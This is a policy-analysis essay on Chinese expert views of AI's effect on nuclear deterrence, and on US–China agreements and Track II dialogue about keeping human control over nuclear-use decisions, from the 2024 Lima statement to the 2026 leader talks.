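In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Technology on the Forms of War* (2020), Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University reject the majority view. They accept that AI makes conventional forces more effective, but argue that it has little effect on nuclear deterrence. They regard the AI of their time as a data-processing tool that cannot overcome limits of distance, energy and explosive power. Better software cannot find a hidden missile if the sensor receives no signal from it.

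Some Chinese analysts argue that a drone with a conventional warhead cannot destroy a hardened silo, and that one with a nuclear warhead would be less effective than an ordinary ballistic missile. They also argue that drones would struggle to find and destroy every launcher in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country, and that underwater drones are too few to locate and sink every missile submarine in the open ocean.

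Jia and Wang also expect hardly any improvement in interception. Drones might in theory shoot down a missile as it climbs, but they would have to be close to the launch site, so distance is again a problem. Later in its flight, the missile is too fast for them. AI could help existing interceptors recognise targets, but it would not make them cheaper or much more reliable. Glide vehicles are even harder to stop because their path is unpredictable. Jia and Wang conclude that if enough weapons survive and get through, China has no need to launch on warning, so AI does not shorten its leaders' time to decide.

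Other Chinese authors share the majority's fears but offer further arguments that support the doubters. Li suggests that AI could help the side hiding its weapons by planning launcher movements around the passes of enemy satellites, making submarines quieter and improving decoys. Chen and Zhu propose stronger silos, attacks on the enemy's sensors, and AI-generated images to fool the enemy's AI. China can also build more silos than it has missiles, which forces an attacker to use warheads on empty ones. Chen and Zhu's hope that better reconnaissance could reassure distrustful governments also supports the doubters.

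Simple arithmetic also supports those who doubt that a disarming strike would work. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 37 per cent. The result could be much worse for the attacker if a single flaw in the plan spared many launchers at once.

But much of Jia and Wang's argument concerns drones, and the majority's case does not depend on drones. Nuclear missiles can already destroy silos, whose positions are visible from space. AI matters more for mobile launchers outside their tunnels, because it could direct existing missiles to them. Jia and Wang's argument about the size of the ocean is also weaker for Chinese submarines than for American ones, since an adversary can wait near the exits from Chinese waters instead of searching the whole Pacific. China's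 own conduct suggests that it takes the possibility of tracking submarines seriously. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, cites a study that found China had placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, with the eventual aim of tracking American submarines around the world.

Jia and Wang concede one serious risk, entanglement. They quote two other Chinese experts, Zhao Tong and Li Bin, on a scenario in which American underwater drones hunt Chinese attack submarines. Beijing, unable to tell whether its missile submarines were also targets, might respond forcefully, and Washington might take the response as aggression. This could happen even if the drones had no real chance of finding the missile submarines.

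### What Chinese experts got wrong about American AI

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, an older CSET study, shows how the majority view formed. It analysed 58 journal articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2016 and 2020. These writers expected AI to improve detection, targeting and strikes. They also thought it would undermine strategic stability, most often because it could cause miscalculation or escalation, or reduce a country's ability to retaliate. They worried in particular about an AI-guided American anti-ship missile, software that finds and exploits flaws in computer networks, and programs that support commanders' decisions.

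The study also found that the Chinese authors tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. The CSET researchers compared this with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The researchers judged the Chinese estimates against public reporting, so they could not rule out that secret American programmes were more advanced.

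Some later Chinese work has the same weakness. Ding and Jiang's examples of AI entering American nuclear forces include a command network with modernised data storage and a warhead with new components that time its detonation more precisely. Neither upgrade, as they describe it, involves AI. Better-timed detonation could make a warhead more destructive, but that is a concern about American engineering in general rather than AI.

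American capabilities have moved closer to what the Chinese authors feared. Yuan writes that AI is now deeply integrated into military systems and points to the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which killed much of the country's top leadership in the first hours. Chinese planners who fear a similar attack will have noticed. But the strikes do not show that the United States could find dozens of nuclear launchers across a far larger and better defended country. Yuan also judges that China is rapidly closing the gap in military AI, so the CSET finding describes the years before 2020 better than the present.

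### Is American policy the cause?

According to Jiang, Beijing's official position is that the "unilateralism of specific countries", not technology itself, makes the new weapons dangerous. Chinese analysts' fears give this view some support. Russia also develops military AI and has far more nuclear warheads than China, yet Chen and Zhu treat Russia as another potential victim of American reconnaissance. They worry about AI in the hands of a rival that is building missile defences and has not accepted China's ability to retaliate. The Chinese specialist who wrote for Brookings traces the main problem to the large gap in warhead numbers, which existed long before modern AI.

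China is also pursuing many of the same capabilities, which counts against Beijing's claim. Ding and Jiang list its progress in submarine detection, drones, electronic warfare and laser weapons, and recommend more military AI. They present this as a response to American pressure, but an American planner could describe the same programmes as a threat and use them to justify further American ones.

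Ding and Jiang also give reasons for instability that have little to do with who governs in Washington. Private companies develop much of the technology and want to sell it widely. The same drone can be used for surveillance or attack. Inspectors can count missiles, but software can be hidden in an ordinary data centre and changed within days. The United States has officially promised to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions, but Ding and Jiang doubt this will help, because people under pressure tend to trust machines.

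American policy therefore explains much of why China feels threatened, but a friendlier policy would not be enough to reassure China. Chinese satellites could confirm that the United States had dismantled its missile interceptors in Alaska, but China has no comparable way to confirm that the United States has deleted software for finding missile launchers.

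## What China has agreed to on human control of nuclear weapons

China and the United States cannot inspect each other's software, so their agreements on AI have been promises about what people will do rather than limits on programs. The clearest is the one Xi and Biden made in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, to maintain human control over nuclear weapons, meaning that people, not AI, decide whether to use them. The exact scope of this principle is disputed, and China has been more willing to affirm it than to define it.

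### Seven years of unofficial talks

Before Lima, American and Chinese experts had discussed the idea for five years in a Track II dialogue. Such talks are unofficial, and the participants, some of them former officials, do not negotiate for their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's CISS have run the dialogue since October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds by June 2026. The teams meet in third countries, though they met online during the pandemic.

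Several participants described the talks in a public Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Colin Kahl, who ran defence policy at the Pentagon under Biden, leads the American team. The Chinese team includes Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, and Lu Chuanying, a cyberspace specialist. The two teams published nothing for the first few years, which made it easier to speak freely.

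Each team began by writing memos on how military AI could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, thinks the memos were among its most useful products. If one side believes the other ignores the dangers, it has a reason to skip its own safety checks to keep up. That reason is weaker once it reads that the other side worries about the same failures.

The teams also worked through fictional crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident, and left it unclear which country the weapon belonged to. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Lu recalled that almost everyone kept insisting on a human in the loop. This is encouraging, but a government that fears for its missiles would take a risk by insisting on human control that the experts did not face.

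In August 2024 the two teams published a glossary of AI terms. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they started with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", and compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published rather than trying to agree on shared ones.

China's official definition of autonomous weapons is much narrower than the Pentagon's. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China applied the term "lethal autonomous weapons" only to weapons that, among other things, people cannot stop once they have started and that kill regardless of the target. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so China can support a ban on "autonomous weapons" and still build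 many that the Pentagon would call autonomous.

The two governments also describe the human role differently. Pentagon rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while Chinese documents use the term "human control". A commander could exercise judgment by deciding to release a drone that later picks its own target. Control suggests that someone can still stop the drone. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who worked on the glossary, said the teams tried both to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" and to find out why they understood it differently.

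CISS has held similar talks with Europeans. It organised four meetings in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) of the meetings describes a scenario in which military software mistook civilian ships for something else. It recommends slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to judge, whereas PLA theorists mostly want AI to speed decisions up.

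### Whether the experts prepared the leaders' statement

Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue see the Lima statement as partly their achievement. Kahl said they were "proud" that the two presidents had endorsed a principle on which the experts already agreed. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, credited the glossary.

The dates support Kahl's account. Months before the Lima meeting, the early 2024 Brookings commentary on the groundwork for official talks recorded a shared view that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese team also had a channel to the government, because CISS does research for the Foreign Ministry and other ministries.

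But the United States could have arrived at the idea without the dialogue. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China would have had to answer that request even if no academics had met. Forrest's version of the claim is weaker still, because the experts agreed on the principle before they published the glossary.

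The dialogue probably made it easier for Beijing to agree, by showing what wording Chinese specialists could accept and that the Americans were not using the subject as a trap. Its influence is hard to prove, partly by design. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), the American participant David Edelman said Track II talks are useful because governments have "total deniability" about the results.

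### What Xi and Biden agreed

According to the White House, the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's official account made the same point about nuclear weapons, so each government has put that commitment in writing and can be held to it.

Chinese experts have since described the agreement more broadly. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, writes of "ensuring that nuclear weapons are always under human control", and Qi Haotian, another contributor to the CISS collection, refers to humans retaining "control over nuclear weapons". The leaders agreed only that a human would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Control over the weapons could also include decisions about where they are stored, when they are moved and what they are aimed at.

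The Lima wording does not mention AI that warns of an attack, analyses it or plans the response. Software could even rank the possible responses, as long as a leader chose among them. The American policy of 2022 is broader. It keeps a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision, and "informing" seems to include early warning.

Qi argues that AI at the strategic level is embedded at many points in a large system of people and machines, so it is not simply a matter of "controlling the button". In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection by members of both teams, Sun writes that in many systems that nominally have a human in charge, the person does little more than give formal approval.

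Sun's own standard for nuclear command would allow either a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before it happens, or a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. If a human were only "on the loop" for a launch order, the system could launch a missile because nobody intervened in time, which is hard to reconcile with what China agreed to in Lima. Sun may have been thinking of other parts of the command system, but he does not make that distinction in the passage.

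China gave up little by making the commitment in Lima, since a country that keeps most of its warheads in storage has no obvious use for an automatic launch system. The commitment still has some value, because other governments can now quote it if China ever moves towards such a system.

### What China has supported and what it has declined

China's record on other texts, including the declarations of the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, shows the limits of its support. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits in 2023.

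| Year | Text | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Chinese position paper on military AI | Wants "relevant weapons systems" under human control |
| 2023 | Call to action, REAIM summit in The Hague | Endorsed |
| 2024 | Blueprint for action, REAIM summit in Seoul | Did not endorse |
| 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Affirmed with the United States |
| 2025 | Chinese white paper on arms control | Returns to "relevant weapons systems" |
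| 2025 | UN resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command | Abstained |
| 2026 | Declaration, REAIM summit in A Coruña | Did not endorse |

The word "relevant" in the two Chinese papers leaves Beijing to decide which weapons the principle covers. In the white paper, a year after Lima, the government went back to this older wording instead of building on the more precise promise about nuclear weapons.

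The Seoul blueprint used almost the same phrase as the American policy, calling for human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. Resolution 80/23, which the General Assembly adopted by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, concerns the risks of AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications. China has thus accepted human control as a general principle and for the final decision, but has not supported texts that extend to the systems that support that decision.

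A more innocent explanation for part of this is that China prefers to make rules at the United Nations and may distrust summits that other countries organise. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesman calls for the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. This preference could explain why China did not endorse the documents from the Seoul and A Coruña summits. The United States did not endorse the A Coruña declaration either. But it does not explain China's position on resolution 80/23, which was a UN text.

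Sun's views suggest a more likely reason for the abstention. He considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic" and wants both countries to weigh AI's possible benefits. If Beijing thinks the same way, it would not want to accept limits yet on the early-warning network it is building. Abstaining also let China avoid voting against human control, which would have looked bad a year after Lima. This is an inference from one scholar's argument, not Beijing's stated explanation.

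### The leaders' meetings of 2026

The Biden administration held one round of official talks on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, calls the meeting "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of its purpose. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to try again.

The new dialogue has met at least once. On 20 September 2026, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent held trade talks in New York that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Trade officials can discuss chips, cyberattacks and commercial models, but they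 are the wrong people to address how software handles a missile warning.

Xi was in Washington later that week. In the Chinese account, he told Trump that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with another exchange due by November. It also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that it did not say what would count as one.

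The US and Chinese governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This may have been the outcome most relevant to nuclear risk, although it was not about AI. A working line between the two militaries could help clear up a false alarm, whether a person or a program had caused it.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. That would go well beyond what was agreed in Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he also said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should start without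 a human being involved. Under the last version, a drone could choose its own target once a commander had started the operation, which the first version would rule out.

No written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He does not mention weapons. His phrase covers all AI, but the account does not report that the two countries agreed to it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

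One minister's remarks on television are poor evidence of what the other government accepted, though Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. The Lima statement is much firmer evidence because Beijing published it too.

It is also unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Before the summit, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described a dialogue in Shenzhen where the two countries would share testing methods and set up the alert channel. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne mentions such a session in its report on Trump and Xi's meeting. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

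### A growing norm or freedom of action

On one reading, China is building a norm step by step. It began with a general principle in 2021, applied it to nuclear weapons with the United States in 2024, and now raises human control at every summit. Sun sets out possible next steps. China and the United States could ask Britain, France and Russia to join the Lima commitment, take it to the United Nations, and later extend it to other strategic weapons. They could also divide nuclear operations into stages and agree on red lines for each, which would address the gap in the Lima wording.

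The other reading is that China is keeping its freedom of action by supporting principles too broad to restrict its programmes and avoiding texts that might. The abstention on resolution 80/23 fits this reading better. So does the white paper, because a government building on Lima would have had good reason to repeat and extend it there. Sun's programme is a scholar's proposal, and even he advises the two governments to promote the principles they already share on military matters instead of "rushing into substantive military dialogues".

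So far the second reading explains more. It does not require bad faith. American officials also want to keep their options open, and a government can sincerely believe that a human must order a nuclear strike while wanting the best possible software to warn it of an incoming one. The first reading could still prove right, because norms often begin as vague statements, and governments may find it awkward to abandon a phrase they have repeated for long enough.

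### Politics first

Beijing usually responds to requests for more detailed nuclear talks by saying that political relations must improve first. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Sun writes more generally that technical agreements will remain fragile without political trust. Chinese officials now use the phrase "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" for the whole relationship, including trade, drugs and Taiwan. Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, places the AI dialogue within that relationship.

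The September summit gives this view some support, because work on crisis communications sped up as relations warmed. Lima is evidence against it, because Xi made China's most specific promise on AI and nuclear weapons there four months after suspending the arms control talks, when relations were still poor. Hass and Edelman say their own dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust, and a government most needs a crisis line when trust is lowest.

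### Proposals for mutual restraint

Some Chinese experts have suggested limits that would go further than Lima. Qi wants the two sides to use the incident channel only to find out whether a dangerous event was real, faked or spreading, not to settle blame. He says they should quickly exchange information such as the time of the event, the sector affected, how sure they are about who caused it, and any signs of forgery. This would supply much of the detail that the White House left out in September.

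Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University, proposes that countries agree not to attack AI in each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems and not to put nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms. An advantage of the second proposal is that it covers physical objects rather than software. Negotiators would have to define "unmanned platform", since every ballistic missile is unmanned, but they could limit it to drones that patrol and wait for orders. Russia would be an obstacle because it is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

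Kahl's proposal is close to Jiang's first one. He would add to the Lima statement a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other country's NC3. This rule would apply only if the attacker used AI, and a victim who finds malicious code in a command network may be unable to tell whether AI wrote it. Jiang's rule depends on what was attacked, which is easier to establish, but it would not protect parts of the network that contain no AI.

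A ban on all interference with nuclear command would be simpler to apply than one limited by the tool used or by what the target contains. Washington would also have to concede more, because it would have to give up attacks on China's command links as part of its "left-of-launch" strategy. Beijing has wanted that assurance since long before AI entered the debate, because it would help protect China's ability to retaliate. Americans who refuse to accept vulnerability to Chinese retaliation would oppose it for the same reason.
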